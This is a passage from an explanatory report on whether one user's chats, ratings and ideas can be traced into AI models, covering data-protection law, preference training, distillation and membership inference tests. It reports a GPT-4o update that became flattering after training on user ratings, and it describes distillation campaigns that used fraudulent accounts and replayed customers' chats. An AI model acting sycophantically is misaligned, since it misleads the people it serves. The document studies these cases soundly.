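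OpenAI's statements show that removing names doesn't prevent a firm answer about whether someone's data affected a model. Its 8 September announcement left open whether de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge had helped its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the company told the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise.

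OpenAI could have made this denial without searching for Buckmaster's text. If every dataset behind the model was frozen before early July, none of them could contain prompts from the last two months. The denial covers the breakthrough of 15 August, the draft that matters most. It doesn't cover the earlier months of the collaboration or anything Alpöge entered. For those months, the obvious next step would be to search the kept datasets.

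A search that finds nothing may have missed a paraphrase, so it doesn't prove that the work is absent. The developer can estimate how often the search misses by taking, say, a hundred masked and a hundred paraphrased conversations that it knows are in the dataset, searching with the original text of each, and counting the matches. If the search finds 95 of the masked conversations but only 40 of the paraphrased ones, then finding no match for Berg's lemma is much stronger evidence that the dataset has no copy of it than that it has no paraphrase.

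### What the law counts as anonymous

Companies de-identify data mainly because the law regulates data that identifies a person, as Rijo notes in *Explaining de-identification* (2026). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, a passage in its preamble that guides interpretation, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Pseudonymised data that somebody could link to a person using additional information, such as a table of codes, counts as personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so people lose their rights over it.

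The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has drafted a fuller test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The chance of identifying someone needn't be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. A company checks whether anyone can isolate one person's record, link it with other data, or infer facts about the person from it. Data that passes all three checks is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. Detailed records of individuals, such as long chats, are the most vulnerable. If even a few people are identifiable, the whole dataset is personal data unless the company handles their records separately. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. Under the draft, data can also stop being anonymous when better identification techniques arrive, which makes the experiments by Lermen and colleagues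 legally relevant.

The EDPB judges anonymity separately for each holder of the data, which creates a difficulty for an AI developer that keeps users' chat histories. While Berg's chat is still in her account, the company can match it to the masked copy in the dataset, so it would struggle to call that copy anonymous in its own hands. If she deletes the chat, she removes that way of linking the copy to her.

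This approach follows a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court in EDPS v SRB, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the auditor Deloitte in pseudonymised form. People who had commented complained that nobody had told them about the transfer. The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everybody, since a recipient without the key may be unable to identify anyone. But it assessed the duty to inform people from the point of view of the body that collected the data, at the time of collection. By the same reasoning, a developer could not avoid telling users who will receive their chats on the grounds that the recipient sees codes instead of names.

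The judges also held that a personal opinion, as an expression of its author's thinking, is necessarily linked to that person. A proof is less obviously personal data, but the court's earlier Nowak judgment helps Berg because it treated a candidate's written exam answers as personal data, and a draft proof also reflects how its author thinks.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change because they thought it went beyond the court's case law. A draft of 3 September from the member states' governments left the definition alone but stated that pseudonymised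 data is not personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The position the governments agreed on 21 October keeps the definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and identifiability (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its position then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing definition still applied.

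Article 11 of the GDPR may matter more to a claimant than the definition. It covers companies that hold personal data but can't tell whose it is. They don't have to collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If they can show that they can't identify a person, that person's rights to access, correct or erase the data don't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The text and date of Berg's chat, taken from her export, should qualify, although the company could ask for evidence that she wrote it and didn't receive it from a colleague. A developer also can't rely on both Article 11 and anonymity for the same copy, since Article 11 applies only to personal data.

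The model may retain personal data even after the company has deleted the dataset. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of somebody extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of users obtaining it through their queries must both be insignificant.

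Ted sees no realistic way for a large language model to pass. These models train on enormous amounts of personal data and memorise some of it, and attacks that extract it keep improving, so a test can only give a minimum for how much a model has memorised. Ted makes an exception for data that a company adds in fine-tuning, which can include user chats. For that data, a developer can use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the finished model. If the limit covers all of Berg's chats together, it protects her lemma from extraction, but it also makes it unlikely that the model learned the lemma from her alone.

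## Following ratings into a model

Searching the kept chats for a person's text can miss their ratings, which reach a model by a different route. When Berg clicks thumbs up, the developer may reduce her judgement to a score before a language model learns from it. The surrounding conversation may enter training separately, as text.

### From a click to a comparison

Suppose Berg asks the chatbot to prove her lemma, gets a proof that works and clicks thumbs up. Under the feedback exceptions to the opt-outs, the company may keep the whole conversation along with the click. Anthropic also keeps any custom style the user has set. But it says it doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so an investigator wouldn't find the rest of Berg's chats through the rating.

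Some ratings involve no click. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system that collected conversations between a company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model used each engineer's next message to infer whether the previous answer had been good. Someone who rephrases a request, for example, has implicitly rejected the answer. A user of such a system could contribute hundreds of ratings without remembering any of them.

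The usual training method needs two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and a thumbs-up supplies only one. Some chatbots show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Otherwise the developer has to produce the missing answer. *WildFeedback* (2024) summarised what users had wanted and had a model write the preferred answer from the summary. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) trained one model to guess whether users liked the replies they hadn't rated, and another to turn bad replies into good ones. The "preferred answer" in a pair may therefore be a text that Berg never saw, and a search for her wording could miss it.

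### From the comparison to the model

The developer trains the reward model on many such pairs. It reads a prompt with an answer and returns a score, r. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. If the reward model gives Berg's preferred proof 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The training program changes the reward model's weights to raise the preferred proof's score relative to the other's. The strength of this push is proportional to 1 − σ, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A rating that the reward model already predicts therefore changes it less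 than an unexpected one. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, because only the difference matters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the difference as the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's new answers, and the program adjusts the language model to maximise

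average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer the model has just written, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily to penalise that. The formula does not include the proof Berg preferred, and her judgement affects the language model only by slightly changing how the reward model scores other answers.

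Ratings do reach released models this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several weighted reward signals in reinforcement learning. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI initially assessed that the thumbs signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The combined ratings had probably changed the model's behaviour, but nobody could have traced that change back to one user's click.

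Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and applies the comparison loss to the language model itself. It replaces each score with β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the answer is under the model now than before DPO training. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer's wording more probable relative to the rejected answer's. If the preferred proof restates Berg's lemma, the model trains directly on that restatement.

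### How much of the text survives

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared these routes using 6,554 Python examples written by another model. They counted an example as memorised if the trained model completed it almost exactly from its beginning and a control model trained without it did not.

| How training used the examples | Share memorised |
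|---|---|
| As example answers in fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| To train the reward model, with only the prompts reused in reinforcement learning | 0.9% |
| In direct preference training | 18.2% (smaller model), 19.5% (larger model) |
| Only as prompts in reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% |

The direct preference method here was IPO, a relative of DPO. The team had planted invented file paths containing people's names in part of the data. A model fine-tuned on those examples reproduced the paths half the time, and the model exposed to them only through the reward model never did. Direct preference training memorised just 0.6% of these examples, so even that method doesn't always preserve the text.

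A developer can also combine these routes. *WildFeedback* used its preferred answers twice, first as example answers and then in DPO. If a developer fine-tunes on a rated conversation before using the rating in reinforcement learning, the second stage may not erase what the model learned in fine-tuning. Pappu and colleagues found that 43–47% of the examples a model had memorised in fine-tuning were still memorised after reinforcement learning.

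However, this test counts only near-exact copying, so if a model learned Berg's lemma and restated it in its own notation, the test would not count it as memorised. The 0.9% figure is good evidence that the wording rarely passes through a reward model, but weaker evidence that the idea rarely does. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user's prompts and votes can add new factual claims to a model, so votes can carry content when the answers they favour contain it.

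A written correction carries content into a model much more reliably than a rating does. Suppose Berg rewrites a faulty step in the chatbot's proof instead of clicking thumbs down. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use her edit as an example answer, as a preference pair (her version over the original) or as a cost that grows with the amount she had to change. Used as an example answer, the edit trains the model to predict Berg's own words, while a cost is only a number. A comment such as "the pressure bound fails near the vortex core" falls in between, since a model that rewrites bad answers could incorporate her objection into a new proof.

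Hiding a user's rating doesn't protect the text of the chat. A developer can randomly flip some of the preference labels so that nobody can be sure which answer a particular person chose, although *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that this biases the training. The paper also assumes that the prompts and answers are usually not private, because they come from models or public sources, but a chat containing an unpublished lemma doesn't fit that assumption.

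### Testing a finished model for preference data

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built an early test for whether a model was trained on a given preference pair. For each answer in the pair, the test divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model, ideally the version from just before preference training. It then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. If training made Berg's preferred proof three times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A pair that had no effect on the model would score about zero.

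The team trained models on pairs of Stack Exchange answers and pairs of IMDB film reviews. The preferred text in each pair was the answer with more votes or the more positive review. They trained some models with DPO and others with a reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random pair from the training data scores higher than a random pair from outside it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7B trained on Stack Exchange pairs, the AUROC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO.

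On the film reviews, the same model gave only 0.56 after DPO and 0.51 after PPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to an easy task, because the model quickly learned the general rule that positive reviews are preferred and individual pairs left little trace. A judgement that many people share is therefore harder to detect than an unusual one. The test also needs a suitable reference model and exact probabilities, which outsiders have for many open models but not for ChatGPT. If the developer used a reward model, a score near zero is almost no evidence about whether Berg's rating was in the data.

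The reward model may be a better place to look. In experiments by Pappu and colleagues, reward models trained on the file-path examples clearly separated the good examples from the bad, while one that wasn't trained on them scored both kinds similarly. The planted paths formed an obvious pattern, so this doesn't prove that a test could identify a single pair, but a developer that has kept its reward models could try.

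Researchers still use Feng's test, for instance in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026). Much of the newer work concerns reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which matters more to a mathematician whose problem the developer may have turned into a training task. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that older tests did about as well as guessing on such data and proposed a better one.

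Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, show why the older tests fail. They tested Qwen2-7B on 64 maths problems from its training data and 64 others, scoring how probable the model made the written solutions. Fine-tuning on the solutions raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.66 after one pass through the data and 0.91 after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers left it at 0.49 but still changed the model's behaviour. Accuracy on the trained problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the others fell from 13.2% to 8.8%, though with so few problems the size of that gap is very uncertain. They conclude that detection depends on how closely the training signal is tied to the item's own text.

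Tests of behaviour therefore do better. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the trained model and its earlier checkpoint each answer a question several times, then compare how often they succeed and how far the probabilities have shifted. The test's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only one untrained question in a thousand, it caught 7% to 15% of the trained ones. It worked best on questions the model had learned to solve during training and worst on those it could already solve. It needs the weights, the earlier checkpoint and a way to check answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to human ratings. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for traces in the model's internal layers instead, and report better detection than tests of the output alone.

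### Getting post-training data back out of open models

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the data itself. Chat models learn special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and these markers usually first appear in post-training. When the team gave a model only the opening markers, it wrote a user's question and then an answer, much like the examples it had trained on.

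Researchers generated a million texts from OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data, and used embeddings to compare each with the 939,000 examples from its fine-tuning stage. They counted a similarity of 0.95 or more as a match. One generated arithmetic question scored 0.986 against a training example that differed mainly in its wrong multiple-choice options. A letter-by-letter comparison gave the same two texts 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter matching would miss at least nine-tenths of the training data that can be extracted from a model.

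Their second target was Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on maths questions with checkable answers. Among 100,000 generated texts, the team found some training questions word for word. This surprised them, because the training rewards good answers, not reproducing questions. The result is consistent with the rate of under 0.5% that Pappu and colleagues found for prompts, since 0.5% of this model's roughly 143,000 questions would still be about 700.

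Neither experiment recovered human ratings. The reinforcement learning rewards came from checking answers, and the team didn't target the 378,000 preference examples that OLMo 2's developers had used for DPO. The method also requires control of the markers, which closed chatbots don't allow. A close match doesn't always prove that the model trained on that item. The generated texts had an average best similarity to the fine-tuning data of 0.892 with the marker for the user's turn, and still 0.857 without it. A model could write a standard exercise from general knowledge, so finding Berg's unpublished lemma would be much stronger evidence.

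### What the developer would have to log

To follow Berg's rating into one model, the developer needs an identifier that stays with the rating through every step. A random code would work, unlike her account number, which the developer removes before training. If the developer also put the code in Berg's data export, she could ask about the rating later without anyone having to reconnect it to her account.

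When she clicks a rating, or a model infers one from her next message, the log should record the date, the conversation, the training setting and the version of the chatbot that wrote the answer. When the developer builds a comparison pair, it should record both answers and what wrote each of them, since a rewritten answer may contain her idea in new words. The developer then needs to list the reward models trained on the pair, the reinforcement learning runs that used those reward models, the weight each run gave to their scores, and the resulting checkpoints.

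The log must also track the conversation separately from the rating. The same code should appear wherever the text became an example answer, a DPO pair or a reinforcement learning prompt. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that Berg's thumbs-up was used only to train a reward model, even though her lemma was in the fine-tuning data.

With this log, the developer could show that Berg's pair was included in training, but it would need an experiment to measure the pair's effect. It could retrain the reward model without the pair and compare the scores, which usually takes far less compute than retraining the language model. There is little reason to repeat the reinforcement learning as well unless the scores differ by more than they do between two runs on identical data.

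## Following synthetic data and distillation into later models

Berg's lemma can also reach a model in words she never typed. A developer may have a model rewrite her chat into a new training example. Training data written by a model is called synthetic data. The developer or a competitor may then train another model, the student, on answers from the first model, the teacher. This process is called distillation.

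### What each copy keeps

Suppose a developer gives Berg's masked chat to a model and tells it to write a maths problem with a worked solution. With the whole chat in context, the lemma and the main steps of its proof can appear in the output almost intact, though Berg's sentences mostly disappear. The developer could instead fine-tune a model on thousands of chats and ask it to write new ones. Berg's chat isn't in that model's context, so anything of hers in the output has to come from the weights.

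Distillation has the same bottleneck. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a version in which the developer sends the teacher a set of questions, collects the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining.

The lemma therefore reaches the student only if the teacher uses it in one of the answers. Suppose the developer asks a million questions, one in 10,000 of them concerns vortex sheets, and the teacher applies the lemma in 5% of its answers to those. Then five answers contain it. If no question concerns vortex sheets, the student gets nothing, however well the teacher knows the lemma. (Some developers use this selectiveness to strip knowledge out of a model.)

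| Step | Wording | Facts and method | Style | Record most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the masked chat into a dataset | Nearly all | All | Berg's | The link to her account |
| A model rewrites the chat as a problem and solution | Little except formulas | Usually the lemma, often the proof | The rewriting model's | Which chat each example came from |
| The teacher trains on the example | Fragments at most | Perhaps the lemma, perhaps only a general approach | A blend of everything in the data | Which training runs used the example |
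| The teacher answers questions for the student | Rarely any | Only what the questions call for | The teacher's | Which version of the teacher wrote each answer |
| The student trains on the answers | Rarely any | Some of what the answers contain | Close to the teacher's | Where the teacher's knowledge came from |

The link between a synthetic example and its source is easy to lose because a developer needs the example for training but has little use for its history. When one company distils another's model, neither can trace the source data all the way into the student model. The student's developer has the teacher's answers but no record of its training data, and the teacher's developer doesn't know which answers the student trained on.

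Rewriting examples and generating the teacher's answers both produce text. A developer that kept this text can search it for the lemma as it would search the original chats, preferably with embeddings, since the wording has changed.

### Detecting sources through synthetic text

The task is much harder for someone who has only the synthetic text, and not the chats or the model. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Canary's Echo*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on about 43,000 film review excerpts and, in a separate experiment, on 120,000 news articles. They wrote 1,000 canaries (texts planted so that researchers can look for traces of them later) and added a random half of them to the training data, 12 times each. The fine-tuned model then generated a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and the team tried to work out from that dataset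 alone which canaries had been used in training.

The best method counted neighbouring words. It estimated the probability that one word follows another as

P(second word | first word) = (times the pair occurs + 1) / (times the first word occurs + V)

where V is the number of different words. If "vortex" occurs 40 times in the synthetic text, "sheet" follows it 30 times and V is 10,000, the estimate is 31/10,040, or 0.3%. If "sheet" never follows it, the estimate is 0.01%. Multiplying such estimates along a canary gives its probability. The team divided this by the average that the same calculation gave for four reference models, half of which had trained on the canary. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the data.

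The AUROC on the synthetic text reached 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news, although the paper's introduction gives 0.71 and 0.66. A test on the fine-tuned model scored between 0.91 and 0.999, so most of the evidence did not carry over from the model to its output. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable in the synthetic text as in the model. In another experiment, with 16 copies of each canary, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent canaries detected only 4% to 10% of those present.

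Highly unpredictable canaries left the weakest traces in the synthetic text. The model memorised them best, but it seldom wrote anything like them when prompted for an ordinary review. In the film-review data, the most detectable canaries opened with 30 words of normal review and then turned strange. Meeus and colleagues found the evidence in slightly altered word frequencies, with almost no copied passages. On average, 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data and 4.1 when it wasn't, and eight-word sequences hardly ever appeared.

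These results suggest that Berg is unlikely to find a lemma from a single chat in text by a model that had merely trained on that chat. The attackers also had reference models fine-tuned on the same private dataset, which an outsider wouldn't have. But the experiments tested wording, and they didn't include a model rewriting a chat in its context, where the lemma may survive in full.

### Traits in unrelated-looking data

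Searching the teacher's answers for what the student picked up works only if it is visible in them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to cats. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

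Teacher and student have to start from the same weights. The reason is easiest to see when the teacher acquired its trait through extra training, which changed the shared starting weights by a small amount T. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about J·T, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. Suppose one small training step pulls the student's output towards the teacher's, with squared error as the loss. It changes the student's weights by S = η·Jᵀ·J·T, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

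S·T = η·|J·T|²

which can't be negative. Training on the teacher's answers therefore never pushes the student away from the teacher's change, and usually pushes it towards that change, even if the questions have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the guarantee would disappear.

The effect is real but fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that Cloud and colleagues saw it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning method. LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, whose rank limits how complex it can be. Preferences transferred at medium ranks and faded at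 low and high ones. The effect disappeared when the team adjusted all the weights instead, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a session. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student of a wolf-loving teacher did so in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A developer might test a student, find no sign of the trait, and release it with a different prompt that brings the trait out.

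Researchers disagree about which features of the numbers carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the effect, so the exact data seemed to matter. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's distribution of first numbers, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. Those experiments used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and simple number frequencies may matter less in larger ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which makes it harder to identify a student's teacher from its preferences.

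Subliminal learning helps a claimant mainly by weakening the defence that a developer filtered the synthetic data. Filtering can miss a general tendency if the model that generated the data and the model trained on it share their starting weights, as a company's own models often do. But the models in these experiments passed on favourite animals and colours, and nothing in the results suggests that a proof, which consists of many specific steps, could be passed on through lists of numbers.

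### Identifying a student's teacher

If Berg thinks her lemma passed through one model into another, she first has to show that the second trained on the first.

The most dependable way to trace a teacher model's output into a student is for the teacher's developer to watermark that output. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each position, and the teacher slightly favours the green ones. A student that trains on enough of this text learns to favour them too. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) called this effect radioactivity and detected fine-tuning on watermarked text with high confidence in experiments. The tester needs the secret key and a sample of the student's output.

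The tester can calculate the false positive rate in advance. If a quarter of all words are green, an unrelated model should produce about 2,500 green words in 10,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. If the student produces 2,700, that is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected count. An excess that large happens by chance about twice in a million tests. The tester must discard repeated phrases, because the calculation treats each word as independent. A student that trained on only a little marked text may produce too small an excess to notice, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The same paper found detection difficult in the most realistic conditions when the text had no watermark.

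*Who Taught You That* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers that didn't mark their output. It compares a student model's text with text from several candidate teachers, and needs no other access to the models. Shared word sequences proved unreliable for identifying the teacher, but students did copy their teachers' part-of-speech templates, which are recurring patterns such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. The method works only if the real teacher is among the candidates.

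*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports much better results on models their developers had already released. Its method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven students. On individual samples it was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 56.8% for the best method based on word overlap. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text, so a tester needs access to those probabilities as well as the model's replies.

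All seven students had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the result may partly reflect how distinctive that model is. Seven successes in seven attempts are also compatible with a method that succeeds only two times in three, since 0.65⁷ is about 5%. Because the method picks the best of ten candidates, it will select one even when the real teacher isn't on the list. For their significance tests, the experimenters specified the teacher in advance, so they didn't have to correct for choosing the top scorer out of ten.

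A finer-grained method traces individual reasoning steps in a student's answer to its teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From* (2025) runs each of the distilled model's responses through that model, its teacher and the student before distillation, and compares the probabilities they give to each step. If the teacher gives a step a far higher probability than the original student does, the method attributes the step to the teacher. Few outsiders have all three models. The method also can't trace a step back past the teacher, because it would attribute the step to the teacher whether the teacher derived it or learned it from Berg.

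*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) covers models made by further training another model's weights. Models tend to retain more from data that came late in training, so a descendant should assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in the original model's training order. If that order was random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not follow it. The tester needs the training order and a way to estimate the suspected descendant's probabilities. The tester can then compare the true order with, say, 9,999 random reshufflings. An unrelated model would fit the true order better than all of them only one time in 10,000. The test would probably miss a student model trained only on another model's answers, because the student inherits no weights.

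All of these tests are harder to apply to real models because real models have several ancestors. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open models, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models as distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones. A model distilled from Nemotron might therefore resemble a Chinese model even if the developer who distilled it never used that Chinese model.

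### The accusations of 2026

AI companies that accuse competitors of distilling their models mostly rely instead on their own account logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's product plans, and noted that nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

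In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation. According to Lawfare, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the total for May to July at over 151 million and accused seven Chinese developers in all.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about a July operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 15,000 suspicious users and attributed a core group to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

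eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the US allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Wright (2026), in *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work*, points out that Anthropic alleges a breach of its terms of service and nothing definitely illegal. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) was also careful to describe the February figure as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

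Logs are good evidence of who asked a model for what, and of what it answered, but attribution can be wrong when customers share an intermediary. Anthropic found that accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that another network mixed distillation traffic with that of unrelated customers. Logs also don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the company. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the evidence it describes comes from activity on its own service, not from tests of the released Qwen models.

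Evidence from the student model, such as a watermark or a stylistic match, can show that it trained on Claude's answers, but not whether its developer collected them, bought them, or took them from public web pages. An accuser with both a watermark and good logs would have a much stronger case than with either alone.

In its September account, Anthropic also describes a route into training data that a user's opt-out can't block. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi saved its own customers' sessions and replayed them through Claude to make training data, including cleaned-up versions of long conversations. The sessions contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training, and that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had logged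 users' chats with Claude. If these allegations are right, somebody could turn off training at Anthropic, reach Claude through such a reseller, and still have their chats end up in a Chinese model's training data. A claimant should therefore list every service that handled the conversation, including the one that passed it on.

### From the teacher to one user's lemma

Even if a watermark test proves that model B trained on answers from model A, and A's developer confirms that Berg's chat was in A's training data, B may still have learned nothing from her chat. If there is a 10% chance that A learned the lemma from her chat, and a 10% chance that, having learned it, A used it in an answer that B trained on, the chance that her lemma reached B this way is 1%.

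Better evidence that B descends from A wouldn't raise that figure. The watermark, the part-of-speech templates and the account logs would all look the same if Berg had never opened the chatbot, because they reflect patterns across thousands or millions of answers. Proving the descent shows that one person's work could have reached B through A, but not that it did.

Either developer could also search A's answers for Berg's lemma, discarding those written before her chat. B's developer has the answers if it kept its training data, and A's developer may have them in its logs. Anthropic had enough records to count over 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba. If the lemma appeared in a later answer that B trained on, then it was in B's training data, though A might have derived it without her. To check, A's developer could ask a version of A trained without Berg's chat the same question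 many times and count how often the lemma appears.

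## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A search for Berg's lemma needs the developer's stored text. If the developer has deleted its datasets or refuses to search them, the model may still provide evidence, because training on a text makes a model predict that text slightly better. A membership inference test uses this effect to judge whether an item was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to classifiers, which sort records into categories. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, where inclusion alone reveals something about a patient.

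### From a text's loss to a likelihood ratio

The tests start from the loss that pretraining reduces, which is −log p averaged over the tokens of a text. Suppose the model gives four tokens of Berg's lemma the probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.02 and 0.6. Their losses are 0.69, 0.11, 3.91 and 0.51, which average 1.31, mostly because of the third token. If training on the lemma had raised that token's probability to 0.2, the average would be 0.73.

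The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. This confuses predictable text with text the model was trained on. A stock phrase such as "let f be a continuous function" has a low loss in any good model, while an odd lemma may have a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

Several scores are meant to correct for this. One subtracts the loss of a reference model that was not trained on the text. Another divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. The neighbourhood test compares the loss with the losses on near-copies that differ by a few words. Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, which in the example would be the third.

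In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini and colleagues put the question as a choice between two hypotheses: the model trained with the item, or it trained without it. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, some including Berg's lemma and some not, and records the loss each gives to the lemma. A normal curve fitted to each group needs only a mean and a variance. The test then computes

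Λ = p(observed loss | trained with the lemma) / p(observed loss | trained without it)

Suppose the models that trained on the lemma have an average loss of 2.0, the others have 2.4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the suspect model's loss is 2.1, Λ is about 2.7, weak evidence of membership. If it is 1.9, Λ is about 20. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same measurement catches more members at the same false positive rate.

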